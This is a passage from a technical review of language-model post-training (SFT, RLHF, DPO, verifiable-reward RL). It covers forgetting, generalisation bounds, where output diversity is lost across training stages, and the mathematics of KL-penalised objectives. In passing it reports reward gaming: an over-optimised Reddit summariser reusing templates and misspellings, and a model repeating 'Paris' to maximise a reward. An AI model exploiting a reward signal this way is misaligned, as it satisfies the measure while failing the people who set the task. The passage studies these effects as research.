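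Tuning SFT's settings has helped less. Chu and colleagues tried SFT ten more times on the card images, varying the learning rate and which parts of the network were trained, and no attempt improved as strongly as PPO. Shenfeld and colleagues also tried many settings, and SFT remained at a disadvantage. A poor choice of learning rate is therefore unlikely to explain their results.

### Which explanation fits?

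Reinforcement learning differs from SFT in two ways that could reduce forgetting. The model trains on its own samples, and training makes bad samples less likely. Shenfeld and colleagues separated the effects of these differences by comparing four methods on the chemistry task.

| Method | Trains on the model's own samples | Learns from wrong answers | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Yes | Yes | Low |
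| Training on the model's correct samples only | Yes | No | Low |
| SFT | No | No | High |
| SimPO, an offline preference method | No | Yes | High |

Only the source of the samples made a difference. This contradicts an earlier proposal by Lai and colleagues that learning from wrong answers was responsible. The mathematics suggests why the model's own samples help. Suppose a model answers a question correctly with brief working 30% of the time, correctly with long working 10% of the time, and wrongly otherwise. If training keeps only the correct samples, the proportions become 75% brief and 25% long. The KL divergence of this new policy from the old one is

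$$0.75\ln\frac{0.75}{0.30} + 0.25\ln\frac{0.25}{0.10} = \ln 2.5 \approx 0.92.$$

SFT on demonstrations that always use long working also gives perfect accuracy, but with a divergence of ln(1/0.10), or 2.30. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that discarding the wrong samples gives the closest policy that is always correct. They extend the result to reinforcement learning with a reward of 0 or 1, under conditions that a neural network might not meet. The proof uses the divergence in the opposite direction from their forgetting curve, but in the digit task both directions predicted forgetting well.

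This account fits verifiable rewards much better than learned ones. A checker gives all correct answers the same reward, so training can settle on the ones closest to the original policy. A reward model gives every summary a different score, so there may be no large set of equally good summaries. Training can then keep moving the policy towards the highest-scoring summaries. Karouzos and colleagues used a KL penalty with PPO, and the model still became much worse at summarising the Reddit posts it was training on.

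The results for unfamiliar inputs don't fit this explanation well either. DPO did as well as GRPO and PPO on news without fresh samples. In the 2023 comparison, best-of-16 stayed close to the SFT model by construction, yet its generalisation gap on Sequential Instructions was larger than RLHF's. A heavier KL penalty also lowered win rates in that study. Training on the model's own samples and staying close to the starting point explain well why reinforcement learning preserves old skills, but they don't yet explain well why it sometimes improves performance on new inputs.

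None of these experiments directly tests Yoav Goldberg's idea that SFT teaches a model to assert things it has no basis for. A direct test would sort the demonstrations by whether the model had already learned the facts in them, train on each group separately, and compare how often the resulting models invent facts. In the factuality results from Janiak and colleagues, PPO's gap was slightly larger than SFT's, which doesn't support the idea. This is only weak evidence against it, because PPO started from an SFT model that might already have learned to do this.

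The digit experiment suggests that the idea may be a special case of movement from the starting model. Under the even-or-odd rule, "8" is a correct answer for a picture of a 4, but the network assigned it a low probability before learning to give it. Training on such labels can cause forgetting even though they are correct. A fact that a language model never learned is also an improbable output, so training the model to imitate it could do similar damage even though the fact is true. This would explain the loss of old skills, but invented facts might still have another cause.

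### What a theoretical bound covers

A generalisation bound is a mathematical limit on how much worse a trained model can do beyond its training data. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, derived one for the KL-penalised objective. Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected reward minus the KL penalty, averaged over the whole population of prompts. If $\pi^*$ is the best possible policy and $\hat\pi_n$ is the best policy for $n$ training prompts, then with high probability

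$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi_n) = \tilde{O}\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\right).$$

The symbol $\tilde{O}$ hides constants and logarithms. Apart from these, four times as many training prompts would halve the limit.

The proof relies on what happens when one training prompt is replaced by another. If the objective changes very little for every possible prompt, no single prompt has much influence on the policy, so the average over the training prompts is a good guide to the average over the population. Li and colleagues show that the change is small under three main assumptions:

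- The true reward is available during training, so there is no reward model that could be wrong.
- The reward is a weighted sum of fixed, known features of the prompt and output, and the policy has a matching form.
- The training prompts cover almost all the directions in which those features can vary, and whatever they miss shrinks at least as fast as $1/n$.

The bound assumes that the reward model makes no errors, which limits what it can explain about RLHF, where such errors are one of the main risks. Its setting is closer to training with a perfect checker, although real correctness is not necessarily a weighted sum of known features.

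The bound also applies to the best policy for the training prompts, which an algorithm still has to find. For stochastic gradient ascent, which updates the policy using one prompt at a time, Li and colleagues add a term that shrinks only as $T^{-1/8}$ after $T$ steps. With $n$ training prompts, it takes $n^4$ steps to shrink that term to $1/\sqrt{n}$, or a trillion steps for a thousand prompts. Practical training may converge much faster, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. Their experiments are simulations with 24 or 32 features, and the results follow the predicted $1/\sqrt{n}$ pattern.

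The bound compares the training prompts with the population they came from, such as some Reddit posts with all Reddit posts, so it does not cover a shift to another source, such as news articles. Extending it to news articles would require the Reddit posts to cover their features too, which would assume most of what an out-of-distribution test is meant to find out. Li and colleagues derive no corresponding bound for SFT, so their theorem gives no reason to expect RLHF to do better than SFT, even on familiar inputs.

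## At which training stage is diversity lost?

The first widely read account of a language model losing diversity attributed the loss to RLHF, but the model turned out not to have been trained with RLHF. Later studies have located the largest loss at SFT, at DPO or at the reward step. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the studies' starting points, their measures of diversity and the models' training data.

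### A model wrongly linked to RLHF

*Mysteries of mode collapse* (janus, Conjecture, 2022) describes text-davinci-002, a GPT-3 model that OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions. When janus asked it "are bugs real?" at temperature 1, it gave nearly the same reply each time, saying that the question has no single answer. Many tokens in these replies had a probability above 99%. When janus asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, the model strongly favoured 97, whereas davinci, an older untuned GPT-3 model, chose fairly evenly with a slight preference for 42.

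Raising the temperature to 1.4 hardly changed the replies about bugs, and at 1.9 they broke down into nonsense. In another test, janus rewrote part of a reply by hand, inserting a strange sentence about shadows and substance, and let the model continue. The model still closed with the same sentence, word for word. Lowering the temperature of the untuned model didn't produce anything similar.

The post's original title attributed all this to RLHF. In *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, janus reported that OpenAI had trained the model with a different method. *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?*, a post from the data-labelling company Scale AI, describes that method as supervised fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations and on model outputs that people had scored highly. OpenAI's documentation gave the required score as 7 out of 7.

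The correction doesn't show that ordinary SFT was responsible either. The training loss was supervised, but human ratings determined which outputs the model imitated. Keeping only top-rated samples, much like best-of-N, could narrow a model's outputs whatever loss function follows. The corrected version of *Mysteries of mode collapse* also kept its examples from models that were trained with reinforcement learning. One was Stiennon and colleagues' over-optimised Reddit summariser, which used the same template for post after post and repeated its own misspellings, such as "postponees".

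A forum post from the following year, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* (2023), tested the claim by comparing code-davinci-002, the actual base model, with text-davinci-002 and with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with PPO. It measured the entropy of the next token, which is high when the probability is spread over many tokens. A uniform choice among 101 integers has an entropy of 4.6 nats, but the entropy falls to 2.0 if 97 gets 70% of the probability and the other integers share the rest equally. The RLHF model did not concentrate its probability on 97, and over four prompts the base model's entropy was not consistently higher than the tuned models'. The post argued that the KL penalty should keep an RLHF model's entropy near that of its reference policy, whereas SFT usually has no such penalty.

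This is weak evidence that RLHF does not reduce diversity. All four prompts in the comparison asked for a number, and two imitated a Python session or a command line. janus had already found that a Python prompt made even text-davinci-002 choose numbers fairly evenly. The post later acknowledged that OpenAI's GPT-4 report showed lower entropy after RLHF. Kirk and colleagues also found that heavier KL penalties did not preserve diversity, which counts against the post's theoretical argument.

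### Varied tokens can still tell the same story

One reader replied that token entropy might be the wrong measure. If every story ends at a wedding party, the model has lost variety even if the events before the ending vary, yet the next-token probabilities may look normal. The reader suggested comparing embeddings of whole outputs. The post's author had tried this with OpenAI's embeddings and given up because similar completions came out far apart.

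The two measures can disagree. For example, a model that always writes the same story but varies between two synonyms at ten points can produce 1,024 equally likely texts, which is an entropy of 10 bits. A model that writes one of two fixed stories with equal probability, one about a wedding and one about a shipwreck, has an entropy of only 1 bit, although its two stories have far less in common than the first model's texts.

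In *Attributing Mode Collapse in the Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2024), O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues measured token-level and output-level diversity separately after each step of a controlled fine-tuning pipeline, and found that SFT and reward-based training affected them differently. People studying the same pipeline could therefore blame different stages, depending on whether they examined next-token probabilities or finished texts. In the 2022–2023 dispute, the evidence against RLHF mostly concerned token-level diversity, while the complaints about it mostly concerned output-level diversity.

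### Thirteen checkpoints from one base model

The most detailed stage-by-stage measurements come from Olmo 3, whose developers released a checkpoint after each stage of post-training. In April 2026, Karouzos and colleagues compared 13 of these checkpoints, all with about 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks covering summarisation, code, mathematics, instruction following, stories and contested questions. For most tasks, they generated 16 outputs for each of 500 prompts.

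The checkpoints form three lines. The Think models write out their reasoning before answering. Their SFT data was about 2.3 million examples generated by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct models answer directly, and their SFT data came from a wider range of sources, including several GPT models. Both lines then went through DPO and reinforcement learning. The RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

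The table shows how Sentence-BERT diversity changed at each stage, in points, with the base model's diversity set to 100.

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93 |

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the Think line loses its diversity at SFT, while broader data shifts the Instruct line's sharpest drop to DPO. The table seems at first to contradict the claim about Instruct, which lost more diversity at SFT than at DPO. SFT also caused the larger loss on nine of the 15 individual tasks.

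The explanation is that the developers trained Instruct-SFT from Think-SFT, which had already lost 62 points, rather than from the base model. In training order, the scores are 100 for the base model, 38 for Think-SFT, 62 for Instruct-SFT, 39 after DPO and 34 after reinforcement learning. The second round of SFT therefore added 24 points. Measured from Think-SFT, where Instruct training began, DPO did cause the sharpest drop. But the −38 for Instruct-SFT in the table combines the earlier 62-point loss with the 24-point gain, so we can't use it to infer how training on the Instruct data would have affected the base model directly.

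DPO removed 11% of the remaining diversity in the Think line and 37% in the Instruct line, so the smaller loss in Think is only partly explained by its having less diversity left to remove. On CNN and Daily Mail news articles, DPO reduced the Instruct line's Sentence-BERT diversity from 0.22 to 0.08. The summaries also became much better, with their win rate against the references rising from 20% to 95% as judged by GPT-4.1-mini.

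The reinforcement learning stage had small effects on average, but some individual effects were large. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, DPO raised the Instruct model's diversity by 21 points and reinforcement learning then lowered it by 37. In the Think line, reinforcement learning raised diversity slightly on most tasks, with the biggest gain on the news articles. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that Think had so little diversity left that training could only recover outputs that the earlier stages had suppressed. This is possible, but they didn't test it.

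The RL-Zero models kept 93% of the base model's diversity, but they had barely improved on the base model. They solved 50% to 61% of the GSM8K problems at the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model, 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. Their stories won about half of their comparisons with the base model's stories. A model that still behaves much like the base model will keep most of its diversity, so we can't conclude from these results that reinforcement learning preserves diversity when the earlier stages are skipped.

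### Sampling settings and visible reasoning

Karouzos and colleagues sampled every model at a temperature of 0.6. To check the effect of this choice, they also sampled the base model at its recommended settings, temperature 1 and top-p 0.7. The matched settings had lowered the base model's Sentence-BERT diversity by 11% on average, so they had not exaggerated its diversity. The check didn't include the tuned models, and the low temperature may have hidden some of their remaining diversity.

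Reasoning before answering might also have made the Think models' final answers less diverse. Karouzos and colleagues tested this by inserting an empty reasoning section, so that the models had to answer at once. They report that this did not restore diversity on any task, and conclude that training had built the loss of diversity into the weights.

Their summarisation scores don't fit that conclusion. Without the reasoning, the final Think model's diversity on Reddit posts doubled from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35. On the CNN and Daily Mail articles it rose from 0.09 to 0.22, compared with 0.28 for the base model. The summaries also got much worse, with win rates falling from 38% to 13% on Reddit and from 98% to 50% on the news articles. Some of the extra variety was probably poor summarising, since the models had never trained to answer without reasoning. On most other tasks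 the change was small, so the conclusion holds better there.

### Richer wording, fewer stories

For the creative task, the models wrote stories from premises posted on Reddit. From the base model to the final Think model, EAD rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while Sentence-BERT diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20 and the Vendi score fell from 6.9 to 2.6 effective outputs. Karouzos and colleagues interpret this as the models expressing much the same content in varied wording.

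EAD starts low, even though a base model that writes very different stories should also use different words. One likely cause is repetition within each story. A story that repeats one paragraph until it reaches the length limit lowers EAD even if no other story resembles it. Base models often repeat themselves this way when asked for stories, and low temperatures tend to make it worse. Much of the rise in EAD may therefore come from the tuned models no longer looping, which is little evidence of whether the 16 stories differ from one another.

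This also helps reconcile the results with the 2023 study, in which EAD fell by about half between SFT and RLHF. That comparison began after SFT, when looping was presumably rare, and used short summaries. The Olmo 3 figures begin with the base model and, in this task, cover long texts.

In pairwise comparisons, GPT-4.1-mini picked the tuned models' stories over the base model's at least 97% of the time.

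### How much of the loss was wrong answers?

When a model stops making mistakes, its outputs become more alike because there are more ways to be wrong than right. Karouzos and colleagues separated this effect from narrowing among the correct answers on six tasks with checkable answers. They calculated Sentence-BERT diversity for all 16 outputs and then for only the correct ones, to see how much of the diversity loss remained.

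By their account, 83% of the loss persisted on IFEval, which consists of instructions with checkable requirements such as a word limit. The share was 57% to 64% in mathematics, 38% on MBPP (short Python problems) and under 10% on HumanEval (another Python test).

| Task | All outputs, base to Instruct | Correct outputs, base to Instruct | Share of loss that persists |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.349 to 0.154 | 0.333 to 0.155 | 91% |
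| MATH-Algebra | 0.146 to 0.057 | 0.119 to 0.057 | 70% |
| GSM8K | 0.172 to 0.078 | 0.135 to 0.074 | 65% |
| MBPP | 0.291 to 0.069 | 0.196 to 0.058 | 62% |
| MATH-Geometry | 0.198 to 0.101 | 0.145 to 0.087 | 60% |
| HumanEval | 0.411 to 0.093 | 0.123 to 0.091 | 10% |

On HumanEval, diversity fell by 0.318 among all outputs but by only 0.032 among correct ones, so nearly all the variety lost came from programs that didn't work. On IFEval, diversity fell almost as much among correct outputs as among all outputs, so removing errors explains very little of the loss there.

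The last column needn't match the published shares exactly, since those may cover other models too, but the MBPP figures are hard to reconcile. The scores give 62% for Instruct and 65% for Think, while the published share is 38%. Removed errors would account for 38% in Instruct, so the two shares may have been swapped.

The HumanEval results need more caution. In the analysis of correct answers, the base model has an accuracy of 18%, but in a separate table of code results it solves only 14% of the problems at least once in 16 attempts. Average accuracy can't be higher than the share of problems solved at least once, so the two evaluations must have differed in some way.

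The second calculation is also biased, because it includes a problem only if the model got at least two of its 16 answers right. The base model succeeded on 23% of geometry attempts, probably mostly on easier problems, while Think succeeded on 51%. If correct answers to easy problems are more alike, the base model's score is too low and the true narrowing is larger than the table shows.

Karouzos and colleagues also examined how the loss of diversity affects majority voting, in which a user samples 16 answers and takes the most common one. On GSM8K, voting raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points, from 56% to 80%, but raised Think's by only 0.4 points. Think had less room to improve because it started at 93%, and it was still 13 points ahead of the base model after voting.

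A fairer comparison uses models with equal accuracy. On MATH-Algebra, both Think without its reasoning and RL-Zero-Math, the variant trained on mathematics, answered 49% of questions correctly. Voting raised accuracy by 7 points for Think and by 15 for RL-Zero-Math, whose correct answers were twice as diverse. Karouzos and colleagues therefore link the benefit of voting to diversity among correct answers.

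How much voting helps probably depends more directly on how a model's successes are distributed over the problems. If a model always solves half the problems and always gives the same wrong answer to the other half, voting leaves its accuracy at 50%. If it instead solves every problem half the time and makes different mistakes on the other attempts, voting raises its accuracy close to 100%. Correct solutions with different working count as votes for the same answer, so diversity among them can accompany a gain from voting without causing it.

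### Why some studies point to DPO

In *Mind the Gap*, Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025) had earlier named DPO as the main cause of diversity loss in story writing. They compared base and instruction-tuned versions of five small models and found that the tuned version was less diverse in every case. For two older Olmo models, they also tested the intermediate checkpoints. They used 53 Reddit premises with 50 human stories each, and had every model write 50 stories per premise at temperature 1.

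SFT reduced diversity, DPO reduced it further, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards had little effect. The drop at DPO was steep mainly in recall, the share of human stories that lie close to some model-written story in embedding space. Scores for individual premises declined more evenly from stage to stage. The drop in recall could mean that the model's stories became more alike or that they moved into a style that people don't use.

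On premises from the same collection, Olmo 3's Instruct line instead lost 49 points at SFT and 9 at DPO. The type of task therefore can't explain why the two studies disagree, but their prompts might. Peeperkorn and colleagues began each story with the first 20 tokens of a different human story, because base models otherwise often failed to write one. These fifty different openings add some variety regardless of the model, which may have made the effect of SFT look smaller. The prompt format also affected the measured loss, since the instruction-tuned models wrote less varied stories when prompted in their chat format than when given plain text to continue. The models' SFT data also differed.

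Research on reasoning places the loss earlier, during SFT. Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning*, tracked pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. As SFT improved accuracy on a single attempt, pass@k fell rapidly, and reinforcement learning did not restore it. The Think line also lost most of its diversity in mathematics at SFT, but its pass@16 on MATH-Geometry rose from 50% for the base model to 60% after SFT. More attempts, or a comparison with an earlier point in SFT, might have revealed a fall in pass@k.

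### Data, method and order

The two Olmo 3 SFT checkpoints are the main evidence that training data matters more than training stage. Both used the same training method, but Think-SFT kept 38% of the base model's diversity and Instruct-SFT kept 62%. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of data sources, because outputs from two related teacher models cover a narrow range. They recommend using several teachers when diversity matters.

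However, this comparison used models trained by others and did not vary the data. The two SFT datasets also differ in whether the answers include reasoning, and the two models started from different checkpoints. Any of these differences could have contributed to the gap.

Experiments that did vary the data support the general idea. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025, *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*) fine-tuned models on synthetic text from different numbers of sources and found that a wider range of sources helped preserve output diversity. In the summarisation experiments of January 2026, SFT on a single larger model's summaries left far less diversity than SFT on human-written summaries.

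The same reasoning may explain why the SFT model in the 2023 study still had so much diversity for RLHF to remove. It was trained on summaries written by Reddit posters, a far more varied source than two teacher models. The Olmo 3 results can't confirm this, because the model's final stage used verifiable rewards and a version of GRPO without a KL penalty, whereas Kirk and colleagues used classic RLHF, with PPO, a learned reward model and a KL penalty. Olmo 3's DPO stage does train on preferences, but offline. The small changes in the last stage column therefore don't contradict the large loss that Kirk and colleagues measured after PPO.

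The two Olmo 3 lines ended with 38% and 34% of the base model's diversity. Karouzos and colleagues interpret this similarity as a sign that data affects when diversity is lost more than how much remains, and suggest that raising the final level will require changes to the algorithm. However, the Instruct line began from a Think checkpoint, so the two lines are not independent, and their similar final levels are weaker evidence of a common lower limit than they would be if they were.

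## Why does training on a reward narrow a model's outputs?

The usual RLHF objective, expected reward minus a KL penalty, has an exact solution. When the penalty is small compared with the differences in reward, that solution puts nearly all its probability on a few outputs, even if the reward model is perfect. Some loss of diversity can therefore come from training that works as intended. Real training also departs from the exact solution, and people may prefer conventional text.

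### The optimal policy under a KL penalty

For a single prompt, the objective is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y) - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right].$$

Because $r(y) = \beta \ln e^{r(y)/\beta}$, the reward can move inside the logarithm:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}.$$

The denominator doesn't add up to 1 over all outputs, so it isn't yet a probability distribution. Dividing it by its total, $Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$, turns it into one:

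$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad J(\pi) = \beta \ln Z - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The policy affects only the last term. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the objective has a single maximum, at $\pi = \pi^*$. *DreOPD* (2026), a paper on another type of generative model, gives the same proof for continuous outputs.

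Rafailov and colleagues built DPO on this formula. Solving it for the reward gives $r(y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta \ln Z$, and the $Z$ term cancels when one output's reward is subtracted from another's. In theory, DPO therefore has the same optimal policy as KL-penalised reinforcement learning, which may help explain why it also narrows outputs.

Suppose an SFT model can answer a prompt in three ways. Answer A has probability 0.5 and reward 1.0, B has probability 0.3 and reward 1.2, and C has probability 0.2 and reward 0. B's reward is 0.2 higher than A's, so at $\beta = 0.05$ training multiplies the odds of B against A by $e^{0.2/0.05} = e^4$, or about 55. Those odds rise from 0.6 to about 33, and B ends with 97% of the probability.

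| Policy | A | B | C | Chance that two samples differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 50% | 30% | 20% | 62% |
| Optimum at β = 1 | 53% | 39% | 8% | 56% |
| Optimum at β = 0.5 | 51% | 46% | 3% | 53% |
| Optimum at β = 0.05 | 3% | 97% | almost 0% | 6% |
| Optimum at β = 0.01 | almost 0% | almost 100% | almost 0% | almost 0% |

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward gap of 0.2 means that 55% of people prefer B to A. At $\beta = 0.05$, this slight preference makes the trained model give B almost every time.

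*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) argues from the same formula that a KL penalty prevents collapse, because every answer the reference can produce keeps some probability. The probability does stay above zero, but at $\beta = 0.05$ it is about 2 in 100 billion for answer C, so in practice no user would see that answer.

### Equally good answers keep their old proportions

Dividing the formula for one output by the formula for another removes $Z$:

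$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\; e^{(r(y_1)-r(y_2))/\beta}.$$

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) draw two conclusions from this ratio in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. First, small differences in reward become exponentially large differences in probability, as with A and B. Second, two outputs with the same reward keep the probability ratio they had in the reference policy, whatever the value of $\beta$.

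The second conclusion matters most for verifiable rewards, where all correct answers score the same. Suppose a model solves a geometry problem with coordinates 30% of the time, with a symmetry argument 0.3% of the time, and otherwise gets it wrong. Perfect training with a very small $\beta$ removes the wrong answers and leaves 99% coordinates and 1% symmetry. The symmetry argument becomes about three times as common, but it is still a hundred times rarer than the coordinate solution.

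This is a failure to add variety, although GX-Chen and colleagues count it as part of the collapse. The correct answers are as diverse relative to one another as before training. If training reached this optimum, the chance of solving the problem at least once in many attempts could only rise.

In practice, pass@k can fall. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems for 20 passes, sampling eight answers per problem. Between the fifth pass and the twentieth, average accuracy on two difficult benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The benchmark problems weren't in the training set, so the formula doesn't strictly apply to them, but the fall suggests that training narrowed the model more than the optimum required.

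Chen and colleagues explain this by how the model collects its training data. A common correct answer turns up in more samples than a rare one, so it receives more reinforcement and becomes more common still. The simplest possible policy, a table with one adjustable score per answer and a softmax to turn scores into probabilities, shows the same effect. Under plain gradient ascent on expected reward, with no KL penalty, the logarithm of the ratio between common answer $a$ and rare answer $b$ grows at the rate

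$$(\pi_a - \pi_b)(1 - p),$$

where $p$ is the total probability of a correct answer. The rate is positive as long as $a$ is more common than $b$ and the model still makes mistakes. In the geometry example, by the time accuracy reaches 99%, coordinates would be about 1,500 times as common as symmetry instead of 100 times. A neural network shares parameters between answers, so its numbers would differ.

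*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly argues that the expected-reward objective itself creates the pressure towards collapse. On this view, a KL penalty only counteracts that pressure and needs careful tuning.

The pressure to narrow outputs may have little effect before training stops. In Olmo 3's last training stage, which had no KL penalty, diversity of meaning changed little on average, though Karouzos and colleagues found that wording became more uniform on nearly all tasks.

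### Forward and reverse KL

A common explanation for the difference between SFT and reinforcement learning concerns the direction of the KL divergence, which isn't symmetric. Averaged over human demonstrations with distribution $p_{\text{demo}}$, the SFT loss equals the forward KL, $D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\text{demo}}\,\|\,\pi)$, plus a constant. Because this average is over what people wrote, the loss becomes infinite if the model gives zero probability to any output in the demonstrations.

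KL-penalised reinforcement learning instead minimises $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, as the derivation above showed. This is the reverse KL, which averages over the policy's own outputs, so outputs it never produces contribute nothing. Suppose a group of acceptable outputs holds 10% of the probability in $\pi^*$. A policy that drops this group and preserves the relative probabilities of the rest has a reverse KL of only $\ln(1/0.9)$, or 0.11. Lambert describes reverse KL as mode-seeking and forward KL as "mode covering", meaning that forward KL spreads probability over all the main kinds of output.

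The direction of the divergence matters only when the policy can't match its target exactly, because both divergences are zero at the same point when it can. Suppose a model must name a capital and its country, and the target is "Paris, France" half the time and "Cairo, Egypt" the other half. The model can only choose the two words independently.

| Policy | Correct outputs | Different correct outputs | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
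|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses each word at random | 50% | 2 | 0.69 | Infinite |
| Always "Paris, France" | 100% | 1 | Infinite | 0.69 |

Forward KL favours the random policy, which covers both good answers but half the time produces a mismatch, either "Paris, Egypt" or "Cairo, France". Reverse KL favours the policy that always gives the same correct answer. Moving from the first policy to the second therefore makes the outputs more reliable but removes their variety.

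Real language models choose each word based on the words before it, so they would not fail at this task. But a long answer has many parts that must fit together, and a model may keep them consistent more easily if it always answers in the same way. This could be especially useful on unfamiliar inputs, and it would connect the two findings of the 2023 study. This is a guess, because Kirk and colleagues did not test whether their RLHF models gained accuracy by dropping answers they handled less consistently.

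In experiments on forgetting, models forgot more after SFT than after reinforcement learning. Lambert points out that one might expect the opposite, since forward KL should preserve every mode. But the modes SFT covers are those of its new demonstrations, which can pull probability away from old skills, while reinforcement learning can shift outputs on the new task without changing the rest.

### The target can be narrow in either direction

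GX-Chen and colleagues consider the usual account incomplete because it leaves out the shape of the target distribution. In the example with answers A, B and C, the policy had no limitations and matched $\pi^*$ perfectly, yet B received 97% of the probability because of the rewards, the reference policy and the small $\beta$. Minimising the forward KL to the same target would have given the same result.

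Replacing the reverse-KL penalty in the objective with a forward-KL penalty, $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, isn't an easy cure either. The new objective doesn't amount to minimising a forward KL to the old target. It has a different optimum, for which *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) gives the formula

$$\pi^*_{\text{fwd}}(y) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{Z^* - r(y)},$$

where $Z^*$ is the number, larger than every reward, that makes the probabilities add up to 1. For the three answers at $\beta = 0.05$, the optimum is about 11.5% A, 87.7% B and 0.8% C. That is less extreme than before but still narrow. Equally rewarded answers again keep the proportions they had in the reference policy.

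The title of GX-Chen and colleagues' paper is stronger than its result. The result covers common settings, such as weak regularisation, but a large enough $\beta$ keeps the target close to the reference policy. The amount of narrowing depends on the size of the reward differences relative to $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.05$, every extra 0.115 points of reward multiplies an output's relative probability by ten.

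Researchers still disagree about how much the choice of divergence matters. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) still describe reverse KL as mode-seeking and argue that the field has overlooked other divergences as a solution. The formula for the forward-KL penalty shows that changing the divergence can make outputs less concentrated, but not that it would make rare good answers common.

### Preference collapse

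In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) apply the same formula to questions of taste. They propose that a model should give each answer in proportion to the share of people who prefer it, but only when the prompt has no single correct answer. If 70% of people prefer coffee to tea, the model should suggest coffee 70% of the time when someone asks for a drink.

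For two answers and $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy gives the first answer a probability of

$$p_{\text{RLHF}} = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}\,p_{\text{reward}}}{p_{\text{ref}}\,p_{\text{reward}} + (1-p_{\text{ref}})(1-p_{\text{reward}})},$$

where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is its share under the reference policy and $p_{\text{reward}}$ the share of people who prefer it. Suppose the reference policy suggests coffee only 10% of the time. After training with a perfect reward model, it suggests coffee 21% of the time, although 70% of people prefer it. If the reference policy never suggests coffee, neither does the trained one. Xiao and colleagues call this extreme case preference collapse, and show that replacing the KL divergence with another from the same broad family doesn't remove the bias.

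A smaller $\beta$ causes the opposite error. At $\beta = 0.05$, the same model would suggest coffee more than 99.99% of the time, ignoring tea drinkers. In general, the policy matches the 70/30 split only if $\beta$ is 1 and the reference policy starts at 50/50. This bias is separate from the one that arises when a reward model combines annotators' conflicting preferences into one score, because here the score represents the population correctly.

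Xiao and colleagues found evidence that the extreme case occurs when they sampled pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The reference model's relative probability for one response in a pair was usually close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect that length is partly responsible. If each token has a probability of about 0.5, a response with 20 more tokens is about a million times less probable.

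This is weaker evidence about opinions than it may seem. Any single long response recommending tea is improbable, but a model can recommend tea in a huge number of ways, and together they may be quite likely. Showing that a model leaves out a minority view would require adding up the probabilities of all the responses that express it.

### The KL penalty as Bayesian updating

In 2022, Korbak and colleagues offered a more favourable reading of the formula as Bayesian inference. Bayes' theorem multiplies a prior, which represents existing beliefs, by the likelihood of new evidence to give a posterior. Here the reference policy is the prior, $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ acts as the likelihood, and the optimal policy $\pi^*$ is the posterior, which reinforcement learning approximates. On this reading, the KL penalty specifies how to update a model of human text in light of human preferences, and so is not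 an arbitrary safeguard.

In this Bayesian reading, $1/\beta$ is the number of times each piece of evidence is counted, so halving $\beta$ squares the likelihood. If 55% of people prefer B to A, the odds in B's favour are about 1.22 at $\beta = 1$. At $\beta = 0.05$ those odds are raised to the twentieth power, which gives about 55 and is far more confident than the evidence justifies.

Without a penalty for moving away from the original model, the objective has no prior, and its optimum uses only the highest-scoring outputs. Khalifa and colleagues (2021) gave a language model a reward of 1 for any text containing the word "Paris". Many different texts would have earned the full reward, but the model settled into a narrow set that repeated "Paris" as often as possible.

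Critics of the Bayesian view object that anyone who wants diversity should put it in the objective. Someone making a single choice has no reason to pick randomly between the best option and a worse one. If a user wants ten different ideas, the reward should fall when an idea resembles the earlier ones. Keeping the model close to web text is a poor way to get different ideas, since the variety of web text has little to do with what the user needs.

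Defenders reply that reward models are unreliable, and that a prior learned from human writing protects against a reward model's mistakes. Some also want a model that represents what people write or believe, so the whole distribution matters to them. Much of the disagreement is about whether a language model is a decision-maker or a model of text.

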